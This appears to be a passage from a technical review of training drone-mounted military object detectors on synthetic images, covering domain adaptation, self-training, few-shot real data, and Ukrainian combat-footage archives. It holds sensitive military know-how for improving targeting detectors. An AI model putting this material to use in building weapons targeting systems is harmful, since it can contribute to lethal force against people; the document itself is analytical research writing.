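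Zhou and colleagues tested classification, a video game, and matching people between cameras, but not object detection. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that if all the training images come from one simulator, their statistics differ little, so mixing them adds little. One alternative multiplies each channel's mean and standard deviation by random factors, and its developers report significantly better results in object detection.

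### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment tries to make the features themselves the same for synthetic and real images. The best-known version is the Domain-Adversarial Neural Network (DANN). A feature extractor f feeds both the detector's output layers h and a domain classifier c, which estimates whether an image is synthetic or real. The developer supplies labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. The objective is

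min over f and h, max over c: detection loss − w × domain loss

The domain loss is the error of the domain classifier, and w sets its importance. Training adjusts c to reduce this error and f to increase it, while f and h together reduce the detection loss on the synthetic images. Ideally, f learns to produce features that are useful for detection but do not reveal whether an image is synthetic or real. This lowers the divergence d in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but no term in the objective keeps λ small.

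Aligning the features of synthetic and real images can fail when vehicles are more common in one collection than the other. Suppose half of the synthetic images contain a vehicle but only 5 percent of the real ones do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both collections, the model will report vehicles equally often in both. Its error rates on the two collections must add up to at least 45 percent. Balancing the collections would avoid this, but without labels for the real images, the developer can only guess how many contain vehicles.

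When objects are small, aligning whole images mostly aligns the background. A vehicle of 20 by 10 pixels covers 0.06 percent of a 640 by 512 pixel frame. The domain classifier can lower its error much more by comparing vegetation, sky and roads than by comparing vehicles, so f mainly learns to remove differences in terrain. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, this is one reason DANN has brought only limited gains in object detection.

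Newer methods therefore also align the features inside individual boxes. On unlabelled images, the detector supplies those boxes, so the alignment leaves out any vehicles it misses. Some methods also align the predicted classes and box positions, or penalise the detector if its output changes when the image's appearance is altered.

### Self-training and wrong pseudo-labels

Self-training uses a detector's own output as labels for real images. In a common version, two copies of the detector take the roles of teacher and student:

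1. Train a detector on labelled synthetic images and copy it to create the teacher and the student.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled real images and keep every box whose confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. These boxes are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train the student on synthetic images with their true labels and on altered copies of the real images with the pseudo-labels.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, for example by 0.1 percent of the difference.
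5. Repeat from step 2.

The teacher changes slowly so that one bad batch does not ruin the pseudo-labels. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combines the idea with a method that mixes the feature statistics of labelled and pseudo-labelled images.

Self-training works if most of the confident boxes are right. If the teacher makes the same mistake again and again, the student learns it as truth. The toy detector from the section on detection errors shows how. It gave a shipping container a confidence of 0.88 and a real truck in glare only 0.25. At a threshold of 0.8, the container becomes a "truck" in the pseudo-labels and the real truck becomes background. Ten steps of ordinary gradient descent on these two patches, with a step size of 1, have the following effect:

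| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the container is a truck | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Confidence that the truck in glare is a truck | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Weight of visible wheels | 1.00 | −0.17 |

Wheels were the only feature that distinguished the truck from the container, and they now make the student slightly less likely to label an object a truck. Because the teacher is updated from the student, its next pseudo-labels will repeat the same errors with more confidence.

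A threshold of 0.9 would have excluded the container at first, but it would also label more real vehicles as background. A safer rule is to leave uncertain patches out of the loss. The true labels of the synthetic images also counteract the errors, but only in situations that the simulator covers. The developer still needs some labelled real images to tell whether accuracy is rising or falling, because the student's agreement with the teacher will improve either way.

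### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation takes place after the system has entered service. One approach updates the model without labels. Many networks normalise each channel with a mean and standard deviation from training, and the software can replace these with values from recent frames. It can also adjust the weights to make the predictions more confident.

Normalisation statistics from recent frames can be misleading. Suppose a channel that responds to hot surfaces has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary terrain. A vehicle that produces a value of 5 then has a normalised value of (5 − 2)/1 = 3. When a convoy fills the view, the mean might rise to 4 and the standard deviation to 1.5. The same vehicle's normalised value falls to (5 − 4)/1.5 = 0.67, so it stands out far less because there are more vehicles in view. Adjusting weights to increase confidence carries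 the same risk as self-training, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The other approach changes the image rather than the detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA), which uses a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the main model. DDA adds noise to each incoming image, and the diffusion model removes it step by step, filling in detail typical of its training data. For a detector trained in simulation, this would make real images look simulated. A later method, Synthetic-Domain Alignment, also fine-tunes the main model on images from a diffusion model, because DDA's output still differs from the original training data.

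Changing the input images during live use carries the same danger as image translation. Noise strong enough to hide a camera's defects can also hide a small vehicle, and the diffusion model may replace the vehicle with plausible ground. Diffusion also takes many computing steps per image, which is a problem for live video on a small drone.

Updating the model also creates a hazard in safety-critical systems, because the tests were run on weights that are no longer in use. A detector that passed its tests may adapt to two days of fog and then miss vehicles when the sky clears. Two identical drones that fly over different terrain will end up with different detectors. Investigators can reproduce a serious error only if someone saved the weights in use when it happened.

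For such systems, it seems wiser to collect images in the field, adapt a copy of the model elsewhere, and test the copy before releasing it as a new version. The system in the field stays poorly adapted until then. DDA doesn't change the model's weights, but it makes a diffusion model part of the system, so testers have to include it. The diffusion model's random noise can also produce different detections from the same frame, unless the developer uses the same random numbers each time.

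### Choosing a detector and a pretrained backbone

The choice of backbone, the pretrained part of a detector that extracts features, can matter as much as any alignment method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained classifiers on renderings of 12 kinds of objects and tested them on real photographs. They used ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares every patch with every other:

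| Backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy | Accuracy with PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Photographs with labels | 47.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs with labels | 56.1% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs without labels (DINO) | 60.9% | 63.6% |

Switching from ResNet-101 to the transformer helped more than adding PASTA to ResNet-101, and pretraining without labels helped further. The two networks differ in size as well as design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer. But Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several other studies in which transformers were more robust to distribution shift than convolutional networks.

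The evidence is less clear for complete detectors. Most research on domain generalization in detection uses Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. It is generally too slow to compete with one-stage detectors such as the YOLO family on live video, so its results may not apply to the models that run on drones. ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, does well on unfamiliar images after pretraining on massive datasets, but much worse after training on smaller ones. DETR, which also uses a transformer, has done comparatively poorly on unfamiliar images, possibly because of how it matches its predictions to the true boxes during training. High accuracy on familiar images therefore does not reliably predict which detector will work best with a new camera.

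Some recent methods use image-text models such as CLIP, which are trained on large numbers of captioned images to give an image and its description similar features. A developer can calculate how mentioning rain or night changes a text's features, then shift the features of training images in the same direction. The detector then trains on an approximation of rain or night without any images of those conditions.

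This will probably help thermal detection less, because these models learned mainly from visible-light pictures. In those pictures, "night" is associated with dark skies and bright headlights, whereas in a thermal image, surfaces warmed by the sun have cooled by night and a recently driven truck stands out. Shifting thermal features toward the word "night" could therefore add the wrong change. Visible-light pretraining can still be useful for thermal cameras. RF-DETR, the detector in the infrared study by Eker and colleagues, uses a DINOv2 backbone, which was pretrained without captions, and it reached 0.675 on Kust4K once its training data included real infrared images from that dataset.

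## Adding a small number of real images

A few labelled real images can recover much of the accuracy that a detector loses when it trains only on synthetic data. In TNO's experiments with 15 types of military vehicle, adding two photographs of each type raised mAP from 0.34 to 0.56. Researchers have since studied how much synthetic images contribute once there are some real ones, and in what order a detector should train on the two kinds. They know less about why so few real images have such a large effect.

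### Thermal drone detection with 100 real images

In August 2026, Liiv and colleagues from TNO and the Estonian company Marduk Technologies published the study of thermal drone detection whose image statistics earlier sections used. Its main experiment combined 20,000 synthetic images with 100 real ones. The team used software to pick the 100 from 2,700 labelled images by grouping those with similar features and sampling from the groups. The resulting set had a Vendi score (effective number of different images) of 27.6, compared with 20.8 for a random draw. The team tested the detectors on 3,000 other real images.

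The nine detectors came from three families: YOLOv13 in four sizes, RF-DETR in four sizes, and the older Faster R-CNN. All had already learned to find everyday objects in photographs. The researchers trained each detector on the synthetic images, on the 100 real images, and on the synthetic images followed by the real ones. A fourth version added birds, which can look like drones at a distance. It included 19,875 colour photographs of birds in the synthetic stage and 100 thermal images of birds in the real stage. The table gives mAP@50:95:

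| Detector | Synthetic only | 100 real only | Synthetic, then real | The same, with birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv13, nano | 0.409 | 0.567 | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| YOLOv13, small | 0.378 | 0.577 | 0.612 | 0.634 |
| YOLOv13, large | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv13, extra large | 0.386 | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.622 |
| RF-DETR, nano | 0.437 | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| RF-DETR, small | 0.474 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
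| RF-DETR, medium | 0.467 | 0.663 | 0.705 | 0.719 |
| RF-DETR, large | 0.463 | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.287 | 0.012 | 0.364 | 0.290 |

Every detector except Faster R-CNN scored higher when trained on 100 real images than on 20,000 synthetic ones, and all nine scored highest when trained on both. For the large RF-DETR, adding the real images to the synthetic ones raised the score by 0.250, while adding the synthetic images to the real ones raised it by 0.015. Across the YOLOv13 and RF-DETR models, adding the synthetic images to the real ones raised scores by between 0.015 and 0.063.

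Most of the gain for RF-DETR came from placing boxes more accurately. Poor box placement was the main weakness of the models trained only on synthetic images. The large model's mAP@50 rose by only 0.096, to 0.976.

Liiv and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN did so badly on the real images alone because its design copes poorly with low-resolution thermal features. Too little training may be a better explanation. Thirty passes through 100 images, in batches of 16, give only about 200 weight updates, and the learning rate started low. RF-DETR did better with as few updates, but it used a different optimisation method. The published precision also equals the mAP@50 for every version of Faster R-CNN, which suggests a copying error, so its results deserve less trust than the others.

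The best score was 0.723 for the version with birds and 0.713 for the version without them. All four RF-DETR models improved slightly with birds, while Faster R-CNN and three of the four YOLOv13 models got worse. The version with birds also had twice as many real images for fine-tuning, so the birds may not be the reason for the gains. More importantly, every test image showed a drone and none contained birds, so the test could not show whether training on birds prevents false alarms from birds, which was the reason for including them.

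The researchers trained each version only once, so they advise caution about the difference of 0.010. The benefit of synthetic images is more convincing because it appeared in all nine detectors. However, the detectors shared the same training and test images, so their results are not independent.

For YOLOv13 and RF-DETR, the team checked accuracy on the 3,000 test images after every pass through the training data and kept the best version. Choosing the version this way probably makes the scores somewhat too high, and a developer with only 100 labelled images couldn't do the same. The test images came from four public collections and showed three families of drone that also appeared in the synthetic images. The results are therefore little evidence of how the models would perform with other cameras or unfamiliar drones.

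### How the synthetic and real thermal images differed

Liiv and colleagues compared the statistics of real and synthetic images using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large. The largest difference, 1.242, was in the roughness of the brightness histograms, which automatic gain control (AGC) in real cameras makes uneven. If both sets of values followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen real image would have a rougher histogram than a randomly chosen synthetic one about 81 percent of the time.

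The next largest difference, with a d of 1.224, was in the variation of edge strength inside the drone's box. The following medians compare both measures, and the drone's contrast with its surroundings, across three sets of images:

| | Synthetic images | 100 real training images | Real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram roughness | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Contrast of drone with surroundings | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
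| Edge variation inside the box | 2,948 | 10,016 | 14,023 |

The 100 real training images were closer to the synthetic images than to the test images in histogram roughness and contrast, and came close to the test images only in edge variation. Adding them still raised accuracy a great deal. This suggests that the detectors learned more from the uneven heat and noise on real drones than from the way the cameras stretched the brightness of the whole frame. The medians cannot prove this, because the real images also differed from the synthetic ones in many other ways.

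Liiv and colleagues had added noise to some of the synthetic images, and this worked well for the frame as a whole. Median entropy, a common measure of texture, was 9.86 in the synthetic images and 9.79 in the test images. But the drones themselves remained too smooth. A simulator that calculates heat patterns might partly correct this, and they name it as future work, along with simulating each camera's automatic gain control.

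The synthetic drones also appeared smaller, with the longest side of a typical drone's box measuring about 20 pixels, compared with 43 in the test images. A detector trained on these smaller drones had few examples of larger ones to learn from, which may have contributed to its misplaced boxes.

### Vehicles and the order of training

Heslinga and colleagues added 2, 8 or 24 real photographs of each of the 15 vehicle types to 800 simulated images of each type. Adding two photographs per type (30 in total) raised the mAP of Mask R-CNN from 0.338 to 0.559, and adding 24 per type (360 in total) raised it to 0.762. With two photographs per type, most of the remaining errors were confusions between vehicles that look alike, such as two armoured personnel carriers.

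The simulated images helped less as the number of real ones grew. An army with a large archive of battlefield video would therefore probably gain less from simulation than one with a few dozen photographs. Even as real photographs were added, the detector still did better with fully varied simulated images than with less varied ones.

Liiv and colleagues trained on simulated images first and real ones afterwards. Heslinga and colleagues instead put both kinds in every training batch, to encourage features that work for both and reduce the risk of fitting the simulated images too closely. Neither team compared the two methods.

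Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, did compare them. The three researchers, from the US Military Academy at West Point, published the study in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). They trained a small YOLOv5 detector to find tanks and similar vehicles in aerial images. The 508 real training images came mostly from the war in Ukraine. The synthetic images were either 1,254 frames from the game engine Unreal or 810 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 183 real test images, the results were:

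| Training order | mAP@50 with the two synthetic sets |
|---|---|
| Real and synthetic mixed | 0.700 and 0.719 |
| Synthetic, then real | 0.695 and 0.716 |
| Real, then synthetic | No significant gain over real alone |

The best methods improved on training with real images alone by about 10 percent. Mixing the two kinds of image and training on synthetic images first differed by at most 0.005, which is too small to matter with so few test images. Training on synthetic images last was clearly worse. Each training step changes the weights to suit the current images, and nothing preserves what the detector learned from earlier ones, so a detector that sees only synthetic tanks in its last 300 passes ends up fitted to them.

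*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that found a clearer advantage for training on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones, rather than mixing the two. The proportion of real images may explain some of the disagreement. In the West Point experiment, real images made up 29 or 39 percent of the mixture. If a developer mixed 100 real images with 20,000 synthetic ones, only one image in 201 would be real, and the synthetic images would dominate training. The developer could repeat the real images to balance the two, but the detector might then memorise them.

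### Generating images from a few real ones

A developer can also use the same few photographs both to train the detector and to teach an image generator what the vehicle looks like. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO tested this in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (April 2026). They used 8 or 24 photographs of each of the same 15 vehicle types and tested on the same 449 photographs as Heslinga and colleagues.

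The generator was FLUX, which could already draw a generic armoured vehicle from a text description but didn't reliably reproduce specific types. The team adapted it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W of a layer unchanged and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

Training adjusts only B and A, which are narrow matrices. For example, in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights. At the study's rank of 32, B (1,000 × 32) and A (32 × 1,000) have 64,000 weights in total. Having fewer weights to adjust makes it practical to train on a handful of images.

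The procedure had five steps:

1. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each real photograph.
2. The researchers trained a separate LoRA correction for each vehicle type on its photographs and captions.
3. GPT-4 wrote new scene descriptions in the style of the captions.
4. FLUX generated 150 images of each type from these descriptions.
5. The detector Grounding DINO drew a box around the vehicle in each image. The class label was the type for which the team had adapted the generator.

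The team then trained the medium RF-DETR on various combinations of images, repeating the real ones where necessary so that each source contributed about equally. In a second version of the generated images, called structurally guided, ControlNet made FLUX follow the outlines of a rendered 3D model. These outlines fixed the vehicle's shape and viewpoint, and the boxes came from the renderer. The table gives mAP@50, averaged over three runs:

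| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Generated only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Real and generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Real and guided | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| Real and 3D renders | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Real, generated and 3D renders | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Real, guided and 3D renders | 0.827 | 0.893 |

Adding generated images raised mAP@50 by 0.080 when there were eight real photographs per vehicle type and by 0.028 when there were 24. The generator had learned about terrain, dust and lighting from its original training data, so it could show the photographed vehicles in new surroundings without more photographs of them. It reproduced the vehicles themselves less well, since detectors trained only on generated images did worse than those trained on the photographs used to produce those images.

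Without guidance, FLUX often drew vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, whatever viewpoint was requested. With eight photographs per type, guidance raised mAP@50 by 0.036 to 0.051, depending on which other images were in the training set. With 24, its effect ranged from −0.019 to +0.023, about as much as the scores varied between runs. The researchers suspect that FLUX's tendency to draw close frontal views happened to suit the test photographs. If so, guidance might be more useful for drone images, which show vehicles from above and far away, but they didn't test this.

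Guidance also removes the main advantage of a generator, because it requires a 3D model of each vehicle. A developer who has these 3D models can render them without a generator, and in this test the plain renders were about as useful as the guided images. Using both worked better than using either alone.

Even the best combination of synthetic images still needed real photographs. With eight real photographs per vehicle type, adding guided images and 3D renders raised mAP@50 to 0.827, almost the same as with 24 real photographs per type alone (0.831). All the synthetic images together therefore helped about as much as 16 more real photographs of each type. Collecting those 16 may be easier than building a 3D model if the vehicle appears in public photographs, but it may be impossible if the vehicle is new or secret.

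The team also used 150 real photographs to choose the best version of each detector during training. That is more than the 120 photographs used for training in the experiment with eight per type, so a developer with only 120 in total would probably get lower scores.

### Why a few real images help so much

Hofmeijer and colleagues call this an important open question. One explanation they offer is that real images correct shortcuts. The toy detector from the section on detection errors, which missed a real truck in glare and mistook a shipping container for a truck, shows how this could work. Suppose someone labels those two patches correctly and repeats the calculation from the self-training example, ten steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1:

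| Patch | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Real truck in glare | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Shipping container | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Metal roof, not used in this training | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Synthetic truck, not used in this training | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The weight of visible wheels rises from 1.0 to 4.4, while the weight of a smooth surface falls from 2.0 to −0.9. The two labelled patches also correct the error on the roof, because it came from the same shortcut. So few images are enough only because the detector already had a feature for wheels. Learning a new feature would take many more.

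Liiv and colleagues favour another explanation, that real images adapt the detector to the statistics of real sensors. The edge variation on real drones fits this explanation, but the histograms do not, because they were similar for the 100 real training images and the synthetic ones. Sensor statistics also seem unlikely to explain the vehicle results. Those photographs came from the internet, presumably from many different cameras, so the detector could hardly have learned the characteristics of one sensor from 30 of them.

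Real images can correct different faults. In the diffusion study, mAP@50 and mAP@50:95 for vehicles differed by only 0.024 to 0.066, so the detectors placed boxes well and mainly had trouble telling vehicle types apart. The drone study had only one class, and the real images mostly improved box placement.

Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that if synthetic training produces good basic features but combines them badly, a few real images might be enough to adjust the network's last layers. They base this on work by Ljungqvist and colleagues, who trained the YOLOv3 detector on either real driving images or scenes from Grand Theft Auto V. On real test images, the detector trained on real data reached an mAP@50 of 0.43, compared with 0.12 for the one trained on the game.

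Ljungqvist and colleagues then passed the same 200 real images through both networks and compared the outputs layer by layer with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer, let K be a table of how similar the first network's outputs are for every pair of images, and L the same table for the second network, both computed after subtracting the average output. Then

CKA = sum of K × L / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

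where each sum runs over all entries in the tables. The result is 1 if both layers treat the same pairs of images as similar, and close to 0 if the two tables are unrelated. It was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers but between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that output the boxes and classes. On average it was about 0.7 in the backbone and 0.3 in the detection head, which turns the backbone's features into boxes.

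This difference has other possible causes. Both networks started from the same backbone, pretrained on photographs, and the early layers may have changed little since then. Two networks trained on the same game images also differed more in the head than in the backbone. The comparison used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which left some layers with a single position to compare.

In the same study, the researchers also trained a detector on the game images with its backbone frozen, so only the head changed. Its features still came entirely from real photographs, yet it scored the same 0.12 on real images as the detector whose backbone had also trained on the game. Synthetic training can therefore hurt performance on real images even when it changes only the head. The study lacks a comparison with a detector that has the same frozen backbone and a head trained on real images, which would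 show how close to 0.43 a detector can get with those features.

A detector can learn to recognise both simulated and real vehicles even when their images produce different features. Heslinga and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of the features from the detector that reached 0.762, and the simulated and real vehicles formed clearly separate groups.

None of these studies directly tested whether changing the last layers is enough. A developer could test this by training two copies of a detector on synthetic images, then fine-tuning only the last layers of one copy and all the layers of the other on the same few real images. If both improved equally, the features learned from synthetic images would have been good enough. If the second copy improved much more, the real images must also have supplied features that the synthetic ones lacked, such as the uneven heat of a real drone.

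## Combat footage as training data

The experiments in the previous section used at most a few hundred real images. During 2026, Ukraine's government and an American company opened far larger archives of combat video to outside developers. This footage shows real vehicles through real cameras, so it contains the sensor effects that simulators leave out. But it comes from a single war and includes only what someone filmed, saved and labelled.

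### The archives opened in 2026

In March 2026, Ukraine's government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train AI models on combat footage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, promised that they could do this "without direct access to sensitive databases". Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs it on the footage but does not let them copy the footage.

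Most of the data on the platform, Avengers Labs, come from DELTA, the Ukrainian battle-management system that includes the Vezha video service. By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on it, and three products developed with the platform were in use at the front, according to the ministry's figures in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

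*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (The Record, 2026) notes that Germany reached a similar agreement in April. On 24 August the UK signed an AI partnership that the UK Government says makes it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs (*New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). The first British pilot projects concern low-power AI chips and buried fibre-optic cables that act as sensors, so they will provide little evidence about object detectors.

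The American archive belongs to Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia. In June it offered approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, with labels for aerial objects, vehicles and activity on the ground. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, did not tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from (*Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026).

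### Frames, hours and videos

News reports often mix up these archives. Four of them account for most of the published numbers:

| Archive | Operator | Published size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Ukraine's defence ministry | 5 million annotated frames (August 2026) | Vehicles, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones |
| Brave1 Dataroom | The ministry and partners, including the US company Palantir | None given | Visible-light and thermal images of aerial objects |
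| OCHI | A Ukrainian non-profit | 2 million hours of video (December 2024) | Video from over 15,000 drone crews |
| EView, Ukraine collection | Enabled Intelligence | Over 500,000 hours (June 2026) | Labelled drone video |

The figure of 5 million frames comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. In March the ministry had mentioned millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Neither announcement gives a total in hours.

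Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, credits the March platform with "direct access" to more than two million hours, or 228 years, of footage. The claim of direct access contradicts the ministry. The figures probably describe OCHI's archive, since they also appear in a Reuters report about OCHI, Hunder (2024), *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*.

As retold by other outlets, a November New York Times report added to the confusion between videos and frames. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* credits Avengers Labs with over five million videos, many of them unprocessed, and thousands of labelled ones. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* uses "videos" in the headline and "frames", the ministry's unit, in the text. The accounts could still be compatible, since 5,000 labelled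 videos with 1,000 labelled frames each would contain 5 million labelled frames.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine introduced Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform for Ukrainian developers, in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Over 100 companies had access by June, according to Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*.

Hours and frames are very different units. At 30 frames per second, 5 million consecutive frames would last about 46 hours, while 500,000 hours contain 54 billion frames. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical. If the 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, for example, with 100 from each, the variety of the set would depend more on the number of flights than on the number of frames.

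### What the footage supplies

Combat footage shows flare, rain, noise, camera motion and compression as they appear through a real camera and video link. An effect can be in the training data even if nobody has noticed it. For instance, if the cameras in the archive add crosshairs and printed text, which spoiled the results on the Anti-UAV collection, the training data will include them.

Real footage also preserves how often image conditions occur together. Suppose that 20 percent of real frames are dark and 10 percent are badly blurred. A simulator that draws the two settings independently will combine them in 2 percent of its images. But dark scenes need longer exposures, which cause more blur. If half of the blurred frames are also dark, the true share is 5 percent, more than twice the simulator's. This matters because effects can do more harm together than separately, as Liu and colleagues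 found for blur and noise in drone tracking.

Developers still have to match the footage to where the detector will run. Video recorded on the ground includes damage from the radio link, so it suits a detector that analyses streamed video but introduces a new mismatch for one on board the drone.

### Claims about simulation

Kant told DefenseScoop that the footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type" and unpredictable scenarios that a simulation cannot replicate. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells labelled real data. In 2025, the company won a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

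The claim is partly plausible, because simulators omit effects that real cameras record, and small numbers of real images have improved detectors substantially. But footage from one country cannot cover "every terrain type", and a simulator can show a new vehicle, or a familiar one in a desert, before anyone has filmed it.

Ukraine's ministry also has an interest, since the data help it attract partners. Companies can use Avengers Labs for free but must license the software they develop to the Ukrainian army, according to UNIAN. The ministry says that real data significantly improve recognition accuracy, but its statement, as quoted by Ukrinform, contains no measurements.

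The most specific figure available is the ministry's claim that its system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, in more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This appears to be recall, which can only be calculated if someone knows how many targets were in the video, including those that nobody noticed. The ministry does not explain how it counted them. It also gives no rate of false alarms. A detector that finds 70 of 100 vehicles has a precision of 0.90 if it raises 8 false alarms and 0.20 if it raises 280.

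The head of a company that trained a model on the platform said false signals during training were below 5 percent, according to Fakti.bg. He may have meant 5 percent of detections or 5 percent of frames. If he meant frames, video at 30 frames per second could have nearly 90 frames with false signals every minute.

The announcements from the ministry and Enabled Intelligence, and the coverage by Reuters, DefenseScoop and Defense News, include no test in which a detector trained on this footage beats one trained on synthetic data. A fair comparison would involve training the same detector on combat frames, on synthetic images and on both, then testing all three versions on later footage from units that supplied none of the training data.

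The West Point experiment comes closest among published studies, because it added synthetic images to real images mostly from the war in Ukraine. With millions of real frames, simulation would probably help less with common vehicles, but it could still help a lot with rare ones.

### Labels, missing flights and narrow coverage

Footage is useful for training a detector only once someone has labelled it. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026) that labelling, cleaning and training are always the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. In his experience, good labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, put more weight on quantity and credited his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos.

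At 10 seconds per frame and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about seven years to label 5 million frames. Labelling one frame per second of a 500,000-hour archive would take that person 2,500 years. Enabled Intelligence describes its footage as labelled and validated, but it is unclear from DefenseScoop's report how many frames have bounding boxes or whether people drew them. Any boxes that software drew are pseudo-labels, and a detector trained on them can inherit the software's mistakes.

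Labels on combat footage are less certain than labels from a renderer. Annotators cannot go behind enemy lines to check whether a blurred shape was a truck. If they overlook a well-hidden vehicle, the model is trained to treat it as background, and a test that uses the same labels counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

OCHI stores the video that drones send back, so footage lost in transmission is missing and some flights leave no usable recording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 flights meet strong jamming, and that the archive receives video from 30 percent of those and 90 percent of the others. It then holds recordings of 90 jammed flights and 630 others. Jamming affects 30 percent of flights but only 12.5 percent of recordings, and the 90 recorded flights probably met milder jamming than the 210 that are missing. The ministry has not explained in its announcements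 which flights reach Avengers Labs. If the selection works in a similar way, the archive would be weaker in the conditions that matter for the first British competition, which is for systems that keep working with poor communications or without satellite navigation.

Pilots also point the camera at whatever interests them, so vehicles may appear near the centre of the frame much more often than they would in a routine search. A detector could learn to expect vehicles there and do worse near the edges. Small drones tend not to fly in the worst weather, so the footage would include few examples of heavy rain or icing.

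The UK government describes the sources of Avengers Labs as daylight cameras and infrared sensors, so the platform would help little in training a detector for radar images. Krišto and colleagues found that even among thermal cameras, a different position and distance can greatly reduce accuracy. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detecting a large drone at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are different tasks that each need their own training and evaluation.

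Finally, the footage shows Ukrainian fields, tree lines and towns in Ukrainian seasons. In the Lawfare article *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that American and Israeli combat data cannot replace Ukraine's because they come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. The same reasoning applies to Ukraine's data. A detector trained on vehicles in snow and black soil may do badly in a desert or on a tropical coast, however large its training set.

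### How an archive ages

In June 2026, Russian military vehicles appeared with vivid stripes. In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained that such paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" because they no longer resemble the training images. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, since developers can retrain on thousands of new images, after which the paint can change again. His comments are expert opinion and include no measurement of lost accuracy.

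The older frames remain correctly labelled, but they represent current conditions less well. Adding new frames to a large archive does not automatically fix this. If 2,000 of 5 million frames show a new appearance and a detector trains on random batches of 16, one of those frames will appear about every 156 batches. Developers therefore have to sample recent images more often or supplement them with renders, since repainting a 3D model is quick.

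Combat footage becomes outdated, so a continuing supply is more valuable than a single delivery. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating is Ukraine's advantage over Western programmes that use satellite images and mock-up targets. Avengers Labs receives new data regularly. DefenseScoop's report on the Enabled Intelligence collection does not include recording dates or plans for updates.

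### People in the footage

Some of the videos show attacks on people. UNITED24 Media mentions a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. It reports that using such material has led to an ethical debate, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. The ministry replies that it keeps a "human in the loop". Myronenko says the AI recommends engagement, "but the decision ultimately lies with the operator".

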